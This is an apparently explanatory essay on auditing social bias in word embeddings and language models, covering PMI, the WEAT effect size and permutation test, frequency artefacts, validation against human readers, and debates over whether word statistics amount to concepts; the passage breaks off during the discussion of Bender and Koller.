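# Word associations, concepts and bias audits of language systems

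## Word associations, concepts and the charge of injustice

Language systems are programs that search, translate, classify or write text. They learn about words largely from which words occur together in large collections of writing, and they pick up social stereotypes as they do. A statistical association is a tie between words, or between the numbers that stand for them, whatever writers say about the things named. Association bias is a systematic difference in how a model ties words for social groups to other words, such as male names to careers and female names to family. Researchers look for such differences in bias audits, which are structured tests of whether a system treats or represents social groups differently. These audits are meant to support a judgement about the system.

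A company might build a CV-screening system on a model that places "nurse" nearer to "woman" than to "man", and an auditor who has seen the distances might conclude that the screening system is unjust. Such distances do exist. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took a popular set of word vectors computed from Google News articles and ranked occupations along the direction from "she" to "he". "Nurse" came second at the "she" end, behind "homemaker". The same vectors completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

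The paper mentions CV parsing as one use of such vectors, but the harm it describes in detail is hypothetical. Someone searches a university directory for a computer science doctoral student, and two pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the vectors put computing terms closer to male names, a search engine that relied on them would rank John's page higher. Neither this example nor the auditor's distances show a deployed system ranking anyone.

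### From neighbouring words to vectors

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris, J. R. Firth and Martin Joos noticed that synonyms like "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear near the same words, such as "eye" and "examined". The distributional hypothesis is the more general claim that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice, and has seen spinach and chard described the same way, will guess correctly that it is a leafy green.

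In *Distributional Semantics*, Boleda (2026) presents the hypothesis as a causal claim that similarity of meaning produces similarity of distribution. Researchers then infer meaning from distribution, but distribution has other causes too. "Nurse" may appear near "she" because of what the word means, who does the job, or what writers expect.

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A program computes it from the contexts in which the word occurs. In the simplest kind, the numbers are counts of how often other words in a corpus appear within, say, four words on either side. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin use, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times, near "data" 8 times and near "computer" 2 times. The corresponding counts are 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for "digital", and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for "information".

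The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. Dividing by it is necessary because frequent words have long vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. On the three counts above, "cherry" and "information" score 0.018, while "digital" and "information" score 0.996.

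Later programs replaced the counts with shorter vectors. Word2vec, the software behind the Google News vectors, trains a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another. When "apricot" and "jam" occur together, it moves the vector for "apricot" slightly towards that for "jam" and away from those of randomly drawn words. After training, only the vectors are needed. In terms of these vectors, the auditor finds that cos(nurse, woman) is greater than cos(nurse, man). Bolukbasi and colleagues take this inequality as the sign of bias. They point out that the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" is unremarkable in itself, since nurses and women are all human.

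### Vectors that change with the context

Word2vec gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, start from a similar table of vectors and then alter them. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains the mechanism, called attention. At each layer, the model compares the current word with the words before it using dot products, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix information from the earlier words into the current vector. In the full version, learned matrices first transform each vector so that the model can compare words in several respects at once. The next layer repeats the process on the output, and a model may have 12 layers or more than 96. As a result, "bank" has a different vector after "pond" than it does in a sentence about loans.

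Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector varies with context in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In every layer, a single fixed vector for a word explained on average less than 5% of that variation. The figure is specific to those models, but attention is still the standard mechanism for making a word's vector depend on its context.

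A large language model's vector for "nurse" in "my brother is a nurse" differs from its vector in "my sister is a nurse", and both change from layer to layer. An auditor therefore has no single distance between "nurse" and "woman" to report, and has to either choose which sentences and layers to measure or test what the model writes instead.

### Four readings of one tie

Even if the measurement is sound, the statement that "nurse" is associated with "woman" could be about texts, the workforce, people's minds or the English language.

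As a statement about texts, an association between "nurse" and "female" means that the words occur in related contexts. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, notes that "nurse" occurs far more often in sentences whose pronouns are "she" or "her". Yet Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers often leave common assumptions unsaid, so counting adjacent pairs would make nursing look like a man's job. Word vectors still place "nurse" closer to "female" because they reflect what linguists call second-order co-occurrence, in which two words count as alike if they have similar neighbours, even if they never appear side by side.

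Most nurses are women, and word vectors carry some information about employment facts like this one. Jurafsky and Martin cite Garg and colleagues (2018), who studied texts from across the twentieth century and found that the closeness of occupation words to women's names, relative to men's, correlated with the actual share of women in those occupations. The vectors also exaggerated the imbalance, so cosine similarities are a poor substitute for labour survey data.

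People may associate nurses with women, and could continue to do so even in a town where half the nurses were men. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, review evidence that word vectors contain similar associations. Psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and interpret faster sorting as a closer mental association. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets, reproduced the direction of eight such findings. Caliskan and Lewis also describe translation programs that turned a sentence with a gender-neutral pronoun into "She is a nurse". They think stereotypes almost certainly shape what people write, but few researchers had directly tested whether reading teaches people stereotypes.

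Finally, being a woman could be part of what "nurse" means, as being female is part of what "sister" means. Resnik tests whether something is part of a word's meaning by checking whether denying it produces a contradiction. It is contradictory to say that someone is a nurse but does not work in healthcare. "He is a nurse" is not contradictory, so by this test gender is not part of the word's meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also classify "nurse" as gender-neutral, unlike "brother" or "businesswoman", which have a gender by definition. But the test assumes one of several views of what meanings are.

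### What a concept might be

A concept lets a thinker sort things into a kind and reason about why they belong to it. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy treat a word's meaning as a pointer to part of a person's conceptual knowledge. In their example, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of her dog, Fred. She doesn't mention feeding or walks, but Todd understands the excuse because the word "dog" gives him access to what he knows about dogs. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept consists of.

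The classical theory identifies a concept with a definition, a set of simpler concepts that are each necessary and together sufficient. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is BACHELOR, which breaks down into UNMARRIED and MAN. For NURSE the components might be a person, healthcare and certain duties, and the list either includes WOMAN or does not. The same list then explains how people acquire and apply the concept and what it refers to. Hardly any such lists have survived scrutiny. In 1963 Edmund Gettier challenged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. The theory also does not explain why people are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

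Prototype theory, which draws on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, starts from that difference in speed. A prototype is the set of features that people take to be typical of a kind, whether or not they define it. On this theory, a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of those features. Being a woman could then belong to the concept NURSE without being a requirement, and a man would be a nurse in the way that a plum is a fruit. The theory does best with quick judgements, but if a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, even children, still call it a dog. Prototypes also combine awkwardly. People think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, for example, though that feature comes from neither their prototype of a pet nor that of a fish.

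Causal theories place the content of a concept outside the head. Saul Kripke imagined that Kurt Gödel had stolen his proof of the incompleteness of arithmetic from a man named Schmitt. If "Gödel" meant "the discoverer of incompleteness", speakers who used the name would be talking about Schmitt. Kripke thought they would still be talking about Gödel, because a causal relation connects the name to him. Jerry Fodor and others held a similar view of concepts in general, on which a concept is about nurses because of its relation to actual nurses, whatever its owner believes about them. Two people can therefore share the concept even if one of them pictures every nurse as a woman. Critics have questioned whether everyone has Kripke's intuition about the Gödel case. Causal theories also leave the findings on apples and plums in need of some other explanation.

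The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as unsettled, and some philosophers hold that a single concept has several of these structures at once. There is a further dispute about whether a model that has learned only from text could have a concept in any of these senses.

### Four links from text to injustice

The auditor infers injustice in four steps: the text produces a score, the score reveals a meaning, the meaning determines what the system does, and what the system does is unjust. Each step needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be wrong even if the other three are right.

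A score may misrepresent the text. Word2vec starts from random numbers and draws random words as it trains, so two runs on the same corpus can produce different vectors, and a few documents can strongly influence the result. An auditor who measures only one set of vectors may therefore find a quirk of that run. Jurafsky and Martin recommend training several sets on resampled documents and averaging the results. They also cite findings that gendered words become more gendered in the vectors than they were in the text, so even a stable score can overstate how gendered the text is.

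A single association score can reflect very different kinds of connection between words. Resnik compares three true statements about nurses: that they are healthcare workers, that they are likely to wear blue at work, and that they are likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion. Only the first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two happen to be true at present. It is acceptable to guess who is a nurse from the colour of a uniform, but offensive to assume at a party that the woman in the dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in the suit. Resnik argues that training on text gives a model no basis for telling such cases apart, because the links from "nurse" to "hospital" and to "she" are both just a matter of how often the words occur together. This argument is based on how training works, and experiments are needed to show whether trained models actually fail to distinguish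 the cases.

An association in a system's representations does not determine what the system will do. A screening program might compare licences and years of experience without using the tie between "nurse" and "woman". Conversely, Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models that produced favourable words for African Americans when asked about them directly still showed prejudice based on dialect. A reassuring answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will sort applications.

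Suppose the program does mark men down for nursing posts, or women for posts as doctors. Jurafsky and Martin would call this an allocational harm, the unfair distribution of goods such as jobs or credit, as distinct from a representational harm, which demeans or ignores a group. Calling the distribution unfair is a judgement that a difference in rankings alone does not justify. Resnik proposes making the judgement explicit by comparing the system's outputs with those it would give if its representation of the input lacked all information that it is unacceptable to use. As Resnik describes it in words, harmful bias grows with the influence of that information. The printed formula takes the inverse of the difference between the two sets of outputs, which would give the worst score to a system that ignored the forbidden information altogether, so the verbal description is the better guide. Somebody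 must first decide which information is unacceptable, and that decision cannot be derived from word frequencies. On accounts of structural injustice, the judgement also depends on the social arrangements that the rankings contribute to.

If a link in the argument fails, the charge against the screening system is unproven, but it may still be true. The program could unjustly penalise applicants for career breaks even if its vector for "nurse" lay exactly midway between "woman" and "man".

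## How text becomes an association score, and what the score measures

To score how closely "nurse" is associated with "woman" in a collection of texts, an auditor has to choose what to count, what to compare and what to divide by. These choices affect what the score can be evidence of.

### From counts to pointwise mutual information

The simplest approach is to count how often "nurse" appears near "she" and how often it appears near "he". Raw counts mislead because some words are more common than others overall. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports about 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in an April 2021 copy of the English Wikipedia. A word with no gender association would still appear near "he" more than three times as often as near "she".

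Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if their positions in the text were unrelated:

PMI(a, w) = log [ p(a, w) / (p(a) p(w)) ]

Here p(a, w) is the probability of finding both words within a fixed window, such as ten words, and p(a) and p(w) are the probabilities of finding each word, with or without the other. PMI is zero when the words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive when they appear together more often, and negative when they appear together less often.

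Suppose a small corpus yields a million pairs of neighbouring words. "She" occurs in 10,000 of them, "he" in 30,000 and "nurse" in 1,000. By chance alone, "nurse" would appear next to "she" 10 times and next to "he" 30 times. If the actual counts are 40 and 30, the PMI of "nurse" is 2 with "she" (the base-2 logarithm of 40/10) and 0 with "he", even though the counts are fairly similar.

Valentini and colleagues subtract one PMI from the other to get a bias score. The overall frequency of the word cancels out, which leaves

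PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

where A is a list of female terms and B a list of male terms. In the example the score is 2, which means that a neighbour of "she" is four times as likely to be "nurse" as a neighbour of "he" is. An auditor who doubts the figure can go back to the sentences that produced it.

Those sentences may not be about female nurses. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, counts how often gendered words and occupations share a sentence, and notes that this method wrongly treats "he went to the doctor" as a reference to a male doctor. PMI has the same weakness. It is also unreliable for rare words, because one or two chance co-occurrences can produce a high score. It counts only words that appear near each other, so it misses second-order ties.

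A PMI of zero means that two words occur together as often as they would by chance, which is not necessarily the unbiased state. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023) assumes that in an ideal unbiased world, words like "honourable" would have a PMI of about zero with every gender and race. That seems reasonable for praise, but less obviously so for "nurse" in news reports about a workforce that consists mostly of women. Auditors have to choose the reference standard for what counts as unbiased, because no formula supplies it.

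### From vectors to WEAT

Word vectors do register second-order ties. A word's vector can be a list of its PMI with every other word in the vocabulary, and two such lists can be compared by their cosine. Word2vec and GloVe, a program that works from co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus, produce much shorter lists. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) observes that this shortening considerably strengthens the signal of stereotypes, and that earlier pilot work with raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results. Shortening the lists also makes it hard to trace a cosine back to particular sentences.

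Caliskan and colleagues designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to imitate the psychologists' timed sorting task, which is called the Implicit Association Test. WEAT needs four lists of words. Two lists of target words, X and Y, might hold occupations, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, might hold female and male terms. For each target word w, the auditor first computes

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

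The first mean is over all the words a in A, and the second is over all the words b in B. A positive s means w is closer to the female terms on average. If A contains only "woman" and B contains only "man", s("nurse") is the difference between the two cosines that the auditor started from.

The effect size d then compares the two target lists:

d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

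Finally, a permutation test estimates how easily chance could have produced the separation. Its test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum of s over Y. The auditor pools the target words, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger value than the original split into X and Y.

### A worked example

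In this example with invented scores, X contains "nurse" and "receptionist", with s values of 0.20 and 0.16, and Y contains "engineer" and "mechanic", with −0.12 and −0.16. The mean is 0.18 for X and −0.14 for Y, a difference of 0.32. The mean of all four values is 0.02, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.104. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a population standard deviation of about 0.161, so d is 0.32/0.161, or about 1.98.

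A d of 1.98 is well above 0.8, which psychologists usually consider a large effect, and close to 2, the maximum when X and Y are equally long. The maximum exists because the standard deviation in the denominator covers both lists and so grows with the gap between their average scores. If all the words in X had one score and all the words in Y another, the standard deviation would be exactly half the gap, so d would be 2. With so few words, the choice of formula also matters. The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would lower d to 1.72.

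If every s is ten times smaller (0.020, 0.016, −0.012 and −0.016), the difference between the means falls to 0.032 and the standard deviation to 0.0161, so d is still 1.98. Adding 0.2 to each of the original scores also leaves d unchanged, although "engineer" and "mechanic" would then be closer to the female terms than to the male ones. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not how strong the associations are or which side of zero they fall on. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* takes a larger effect size to mean a more biased set of vectors, but the example shows that this inference is unsafe.

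Using the undivided scores instead does not solve the problem, because their size depends on how the auditor built the vectors. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) examined the measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, which averages how closely supposedly neutral words align with a gender direction. On Google News vectors, it gave 0.08 for 327 occupations. When Mirzaev and colleagues trained vectors on one sample of Wikipedia articles, the measure shrank towards zero as they added dimensions, because any two vectors tend to lie closer to a right angle when there are more dimensions. The number of dimensions sometimes even affected whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored higher. Dividing by a standard deviation, as WEAT does, removes this kind of artefact but also removes real differences in strength.

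The permutation test has little data here. The real statistic is 0.36 − (−0.28) = 0.64. Four words can be split into a first and a second pair in only six ways, and the other five splits give 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.64. No split exceeds 0.64, so the formula as Caliskan and colleagues print it gives a p-value of zero, which four words are too few to justify. Counting the real split among the successes, as is common practice, gives one in six, or about 0.17, which is the lowest value this method can give with four words, however strong the association. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, and very small p-values become possible.

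### What the scores matched

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to word vectors that GloVe's developers had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They looked for published Implicit Association Tests on general social attitudes that used words instead of pictures, and every test they tried gave a result in the same direction as the original.

| Target words | Attribute words | d, human test | d, WEAT |
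|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male terms, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male terms, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
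| Mental disease, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Caliskan and colleagues included the first two rows because they have nothing to do with injustice. A method that recovers the pleasantness of flowers from web text is detecting something real. But they also point out that the two columns of numbers are not comparable, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words rather than people. The 1.81 for careers and families means that sixteen first names fell into two almost separate groups. Although it is more than twice the score for the 39,000 people who took the human test, it doesn't show that the web is that much more sexist than they are.

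Caliskan and colleagues also tested the names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical apart from the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the WEAT, those names were closer to pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 on two lists of attributes. Caliskan's group presents this as support for the view that implicit bias helps explain the employers' behaviour. But the employers never saw the vectors, so the result shows that the pattern in text matches the pattern in hiring, not whether one contributes to the other.

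A second method compares scores with population statistics. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues divided each word's s by the standard deviation of its cosines with all the attribute words. The results had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in official US figures for 2015. For first names that both men and women have, the correlation with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

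Garg and colleagues (2018) compared twentieth-century texts with census figures. They measured straight-line distances between vectors instead of cosines, but averaged them over lists of words in much the same way. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, reports that their scores for a recent set of Google News vectors also correlated strongly with employment figures. Social scientists took such matches as a sign that old texts could reveal the stereotypes of people who can no longer be surveyed.

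A high correlation means that the scores rank occupations in roughly the right order and space them out fairly evenly. The scores could still be exaggerated, since doubling every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The match also varies by subject. Morgan (2020) and a co-author compared public word vectors with surveys of people's beliefs on seventeen dimensions of social meaning. The vectors and surveys agreed closely on average, but much more closely for gender than for race. Morgan and the co-author thought researchers could rely on the results only for the most salient biases.

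These studies leave it unclear what a score measures. Scores from the same vectors correlate with both people's reaction times and the make-up of the workforce, so neither correlation shows which of them the score measures. It might also measure a third factor that correlates with both.

### Rare names and negative words

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found just such a third thing. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. To get comparable vectors for each area, they trained a common model on a sample from all of them and then continued the training on 500,000 tweets from the area in question. They ran WEAT on each result with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues had used, repeated the process five times and averaged the scores.

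Areas with a higher anti-Black score in their tweets also had higher average bias on the Implicit Association Test and in self-reported feelings. Both correlations were 0.23 and held after controlling for poverty, population, education and region. But three other correlations were the opposite of what we would expect from a valid measure. Where the tweets scored as more biased, white residents expressed less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action, and neighbourhoods were less segregated.

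The explanation is how often people write the names. Positive words are more frequent than negative ones in ordinary language, and word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up closer to the unpleasant words, whatever people say about those who have it. Distinctively Black names are rare on Twitter in areas with few Black residents, so the anti-Black score is higher there. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the relative frequency of the names, the coefficients for implicit and self-reported bias fell to 0.06 and 0.10, and none of the five relationships remained statistically significant. The evidence for this explanation is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls and with the control for name frequency.

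This finding bears on the earlier results about names. Caliskan and colleagues left out some African American names from the original psychological test because those names were too rare in the web text. They also left out an equal number of European American names, chosen at random. This kept the lists the same length but did not equalise how often the remaining names occurred.

The study of tweets is observational, so some other difference between the areas could explain the pattern. Valentini and colleagues ruled out that possibility with an experiment. They randomly shuffled the 1.7 billion words of their Wikipedia corpus five separate times. Every word kept its frequency, but its neighbours were now meaningless, so a sound measure should have shown no gender association. With both word2vec and GloVe, the cosine-based score still gave frequent words a male bias, which grew with frequency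 and reached large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. GloVe also gave rare words a female bias. "He" is much more common than "she", so similarity in frequency apparently showed up in the score as similarity in gender.

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) changed how often certain words appeared while keeping the pattern of their neighbouring words the same. Scores for gender, ethnicity and affluence shifted substantially. With FastText, a related program, making "he" rare enough gave every word a female bias. An auditor who looked up only "nurse" in those vectors would have found the expected female bias and missed that "engineer" had one too.

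PMI did much better on the shuffled text. It showed a slight male skew at all frequencies, but the skew did not clearly grow with frequency, which is partly why Valentini and colleagues recommend it. PMI cannot simply replace the vectors, because it misses associations that depend on shared neighbours, and an auditor who uses it may need longer lists of terms to compensate. Van Loon and colleagues suggest controlling for the frequency of the chosen words or building vectors that do not encode frequency. At a minimum, an auditor can report how often each listed word occurs and repeat the measurement on a shuffled copy of the corpus, since any association that also appears there did not come from what the writers wrote about women or men.

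### Averaging before testing

Even with well-matched words, WEAT can make a result look more certain than the data justify. Each s is an average of cosines over the attribute words, but the effect size and the permutation test treat these averages as raw data. WEAT therefore gives the same result whether "nurse" has an s of 0.20 because it is slightly closer to every female term than to every male one, or because it is very close to two female terms and far from the rest.

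Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that this creates false confidence. They simulated a test with eight words in each of the four lists, which requires 256 cosines, and drew every cosine at random from a single normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so no association existed. They then examined one draw that nevertheless produced an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value on the permutation test. When they compared the 256 individual values instead of the averages, the target lists differed in their distance to the first attribute list with a p-value of 0.02, more than ten times the permutation test's figure. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 0.005 to 0.061, so the difference might have been negligible. For the second attribute list, the p-value was 0.22.

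They chose this draw because it was unusual, which limits what it can prove. Any valid test sometimes gives a low p-value when there is no real association, and with independent random cosines the permutation test does so about as often as it should. The criticism is stronger for effect sizes. If an auditor splits sixteen words at random into two groups of eight, d varies with a standard deviation of about 0.5. An effect psychologists would call medium-sized therefore appears by chance, in one direction or the other, in roughly a third of such splits.

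The permutation test also takes the attribute words as given. Imagine that one of the eight female terms happens to lie close to every word in X, perhaps because it has a second meaning. It raises all of their s values together, and the test registers a clear separation that would have disappeared if the auditor had picked a different eighth word. A low p-value is thus evidence about these particular lists, whereas the auditor wants to know about gender in general. (There is also a separate mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.)

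Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a hierarchical Bayesian model of the individual distances, where distance is one minus the cosine. For each target word, the model estimates the average distance to four kinds of attribute: words in the stereotype about its own group, words in stereotypes about other groups, neutral words, and words about people that belong to no stereotype. It assumes that the averages for different target words come from a common distribution, so the estimates for words with little data also draw on data from the others. The model gives a range of plausible values for each average, and a wider range means that the short word lists leave more uncertainty.

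The control words matter as much as the statistics. An earlier study took an average distance of 0.859 between religious terms and stereotypes as a sign of bias, because it assumed that unrelated words should have a distance of 1. In the same Reddit vectors, only 56% of the neutral words' distances were that close to 1. Comparing distances with an ideal value of 1 therefore cannot show that words like "muslim" and "terrorist" are closer than they should be, though they may well be.

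With these controls, most of the clear patterns faded. In three sets of vectors, the terms for a religion were no closer to the stereotypes about that religion than to stereotypes about the others. The word list for maths and arts, on which Caliskan and colleagues had reported a d of 1.06, showed no systematic difference in the Reddit vectors. Only the gender words showed noticeable differences at the level of individual words. In the Reddit vectors, gendered words were closer than the control words to both male and female stereotypes, at a distance of about 0.6 compared with 0.9.

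Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that word lists of the usual length seldom give strong grounds for claiming a systematic bias. Wide ranges are compatible with no bias and also with a good deal of it, so an auditor who gets them needs longer lists before concluding whether the vectors are biased.

### Checking a score against readers

The scores' agreement with reaction times, résumé experiments and census figures is evidence of predictive validity, a match between a measure and events outside the texts. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from statistical validity, which concerns matters such as whether the measure is stable, and from semantic validity, the degree to which a measure of a text matches what readers understand from it.

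The distinction matters because researchers increasingly use association scores to describe texts. Müller and colleagues mention a study by Kroon and colleagues, who wanted to show that newspapers' portrayals of minorities had diverged from how well those minorities were actually integrated. If the newspapers are distorting reality, a good measure of their content should disagree with the official statistics, so we can't judge the measure by whether it agrees with them. Conversely, a score can agree with outside data without describing the text. The tweets' scores correlated with prejudice in the area for reasons that had little to do with anything a reader would have found in the tweets.

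Researchers normally check a measure by asking people to code a sample of articles and comparing the results with the program's. This does not work for an association score, which is calculated for a whole corpus and not for single articles. Nobody could read the whole corpus and report what they had learnt about a group either, since the earlier study that Müller and colleagues set out to validate covered 697,913 articles from the German press. They instead built small sets of sentences that ought to produce a known score and tested whether people noticed the same association.

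The researchers first assembled sentences about Italians, whom the German press had portrayed in a balanced way, and two emotions, fear and admiration. To make the association implicit, they used pairs of sentences with a linking word. In one pair, the first sentence connects an Italian with an actor and the second describes an actor's performance as admirable, but neither calls Italians admirable. In a pair for fear, linked by "escalation", an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation and a mayor elsewhere fears one. A program searched the original articles for such pairs, using 200 linking words for each emotion. It found too few fearful sentences about Italians, so the researchers took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality. They collected 347 pairs each for fear, admiration and a control set without words from either emotion's lists, and tidied them by hand.

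In the second step, they checked that the sentences had the intended effect on the score. They removed every mention of Italians from the original corpus, inserted one of the three sets, and trained GloVe vectors from scratch. About 300 mentions of a word are too few for stable vectors, so they did this 100 times for each set. They used the same score that Caliskan and colleagues had used for occupations, which is s divided by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the emotion words. The median was positive for the admiration set and negative for the fear set. The control set fell between them, closer to the admiration set, and some of its runs overlapped with that set's runs.

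The third step was a survey experiment with 1,937 members of a German-language volunteer panel. Each person read 50 sentences from one of the three sets, believing that the study was about journalists' language. They then used seven-point scales to rate how positively or negatively the sentences portrayed Italians, and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed towards them.

People who read the fear sentences rated the portrayal of Italians as much more negative than the other two groups did, with more fear and less admiration. Those who read the admiration sentences rated it as more positive and more admiring than the control group did. The set of sentences people read accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21% in ratings of admiration and 16% in ratings of fear. Müller and colleagues had designed the study to detect effects as small as 2%. Contrary to one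 of their predictions, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did. Readers also placed the control set nearer to admiration than to fear, which matched the result from the vectors.

This is good evidence that an association score can correspond to something readers notice, even when no single sentence states it. But the fear set contained many sentences with explicit words of fear and the control set contained none, so readers may instead have carried a generally gloomy impression over to the Italians without registering the links through words like "escalation". Adding a group who read the same fearful sentences alongside unconnected sentences about Italians would have distinguished between these explanations.

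Müller and colleagues caution that their result covers only one group with a balanced image, one language and one pair of emotions. They suspect that the method might fail for groups who face strong, one-sided prejudice, and suggest that a test with occupations could try to tie "nurse" to men. Three sets of sentences are enough to show that the score ranks them in the same order as readers do, but not that a score twice as high conveys twice as much. The failed prediction also makes them doubt that fear and admiration are opposite ends of one scale.

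The panel was well educated, with 83.5% holding the school certificate that qualifies Germans for university, and the average age was 53. Italian immigrants might have read the same sentences differently, and Müller and colleagues ask whose perceptions ought to count. For an audit concerned with harm, they recommend recruiting extra participants from the group the texts are about. An auditor can adapt the design to other texts, but the main analysis took seven days to compute and the checks with other settings took about five weeks.

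### Predicting and measuring

That experiment used older, fixed word vectors, and Müller and colleagues say their evidence does not carry over directly to language models. Guo and Caliskan (2021) had already extended WEAT to such models by running it on a word's vectors from many sentences and pooling the effect sizes. Newer measures for generative models use the text a model writes.

Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that better language models are not automatically better measuring instruments. Developers train and select representations for how well they predict words or retrieve documents. Punctuation, capital letters, word order and frequency can help with those tasks, but a researcher who wants to measure meaning needs vectors that are affected by them as little as possible.

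Plisiecki proposes four criteria. Distances and directions should be stable and easy to interpret, so that a cosine changes little when the researcher uses a different sample of the texts. Researchers should be able to trace a direction in the space back to words or phrases that independent judges would describe in the same way. The representation should depend on the meaning of a text rather than its surface form, which a researcher can test by comparing two rewordings of one statement with two statements that look alike but differ in meaning. Finally, the representation should ideally be organised like human concepts, for example by reflecting which members of a category people find typical, although he ranks this below reliability.

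Plisiecki thinks language models do poorly on several of these counts. Their layers mix grammar, surface form and meaning in different proportions, and the training gives researchers no basis for choosing which layer to measure. In many of them, the vectors are also concentrated in a few directions, which makes cosines hard to interpret. The older vectors merge all of a word's senses into one, but they are simple to compare, and anyone can inspect a word's nearest neighbours. He therefore still considers them a good default for measurement.

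His paper is a review and a research agenda, and he does not run the tests he proposes. The results on shuffled text suggest that he is somewhat generous to the older vectors, which failed a basic test of whether word frequency affects their scores. The older vectors also create a practical problem for the auditor of a CV-screening program. A separate set of word2vec or GloVe vectors is easier to measure than the language model inside the program, but its scores describe its own training texts, and the program may never use those vectors.

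## Arguments over whether word statistics can amount to concepts

A hospital visitor with a stereotyped concept of a nurse expects nurses to be women, so she might walk past a man in uniform and keep looking for a nurse. An association can exist without any such expectation. "Salt" makes people think of "pepper", but they don't conclude that salt is a kind of pepper. Even a good measurement of how strongly a model associates "nurse" with "woman" therefore doesn't show whether the model has a stereotyped concept. Some linguists and philosophers deny that a system could get concepts from word statistics at all.

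### Form and communicative intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M is a set of pairs, each containing an expression and an intent. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.

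Their argument has three premises: learning meaning requires learning which expressions go with which intents, a model trained on text receives only the expressions, and expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the intents. If all three are true, the model will not learn meaning, however much text it processes.

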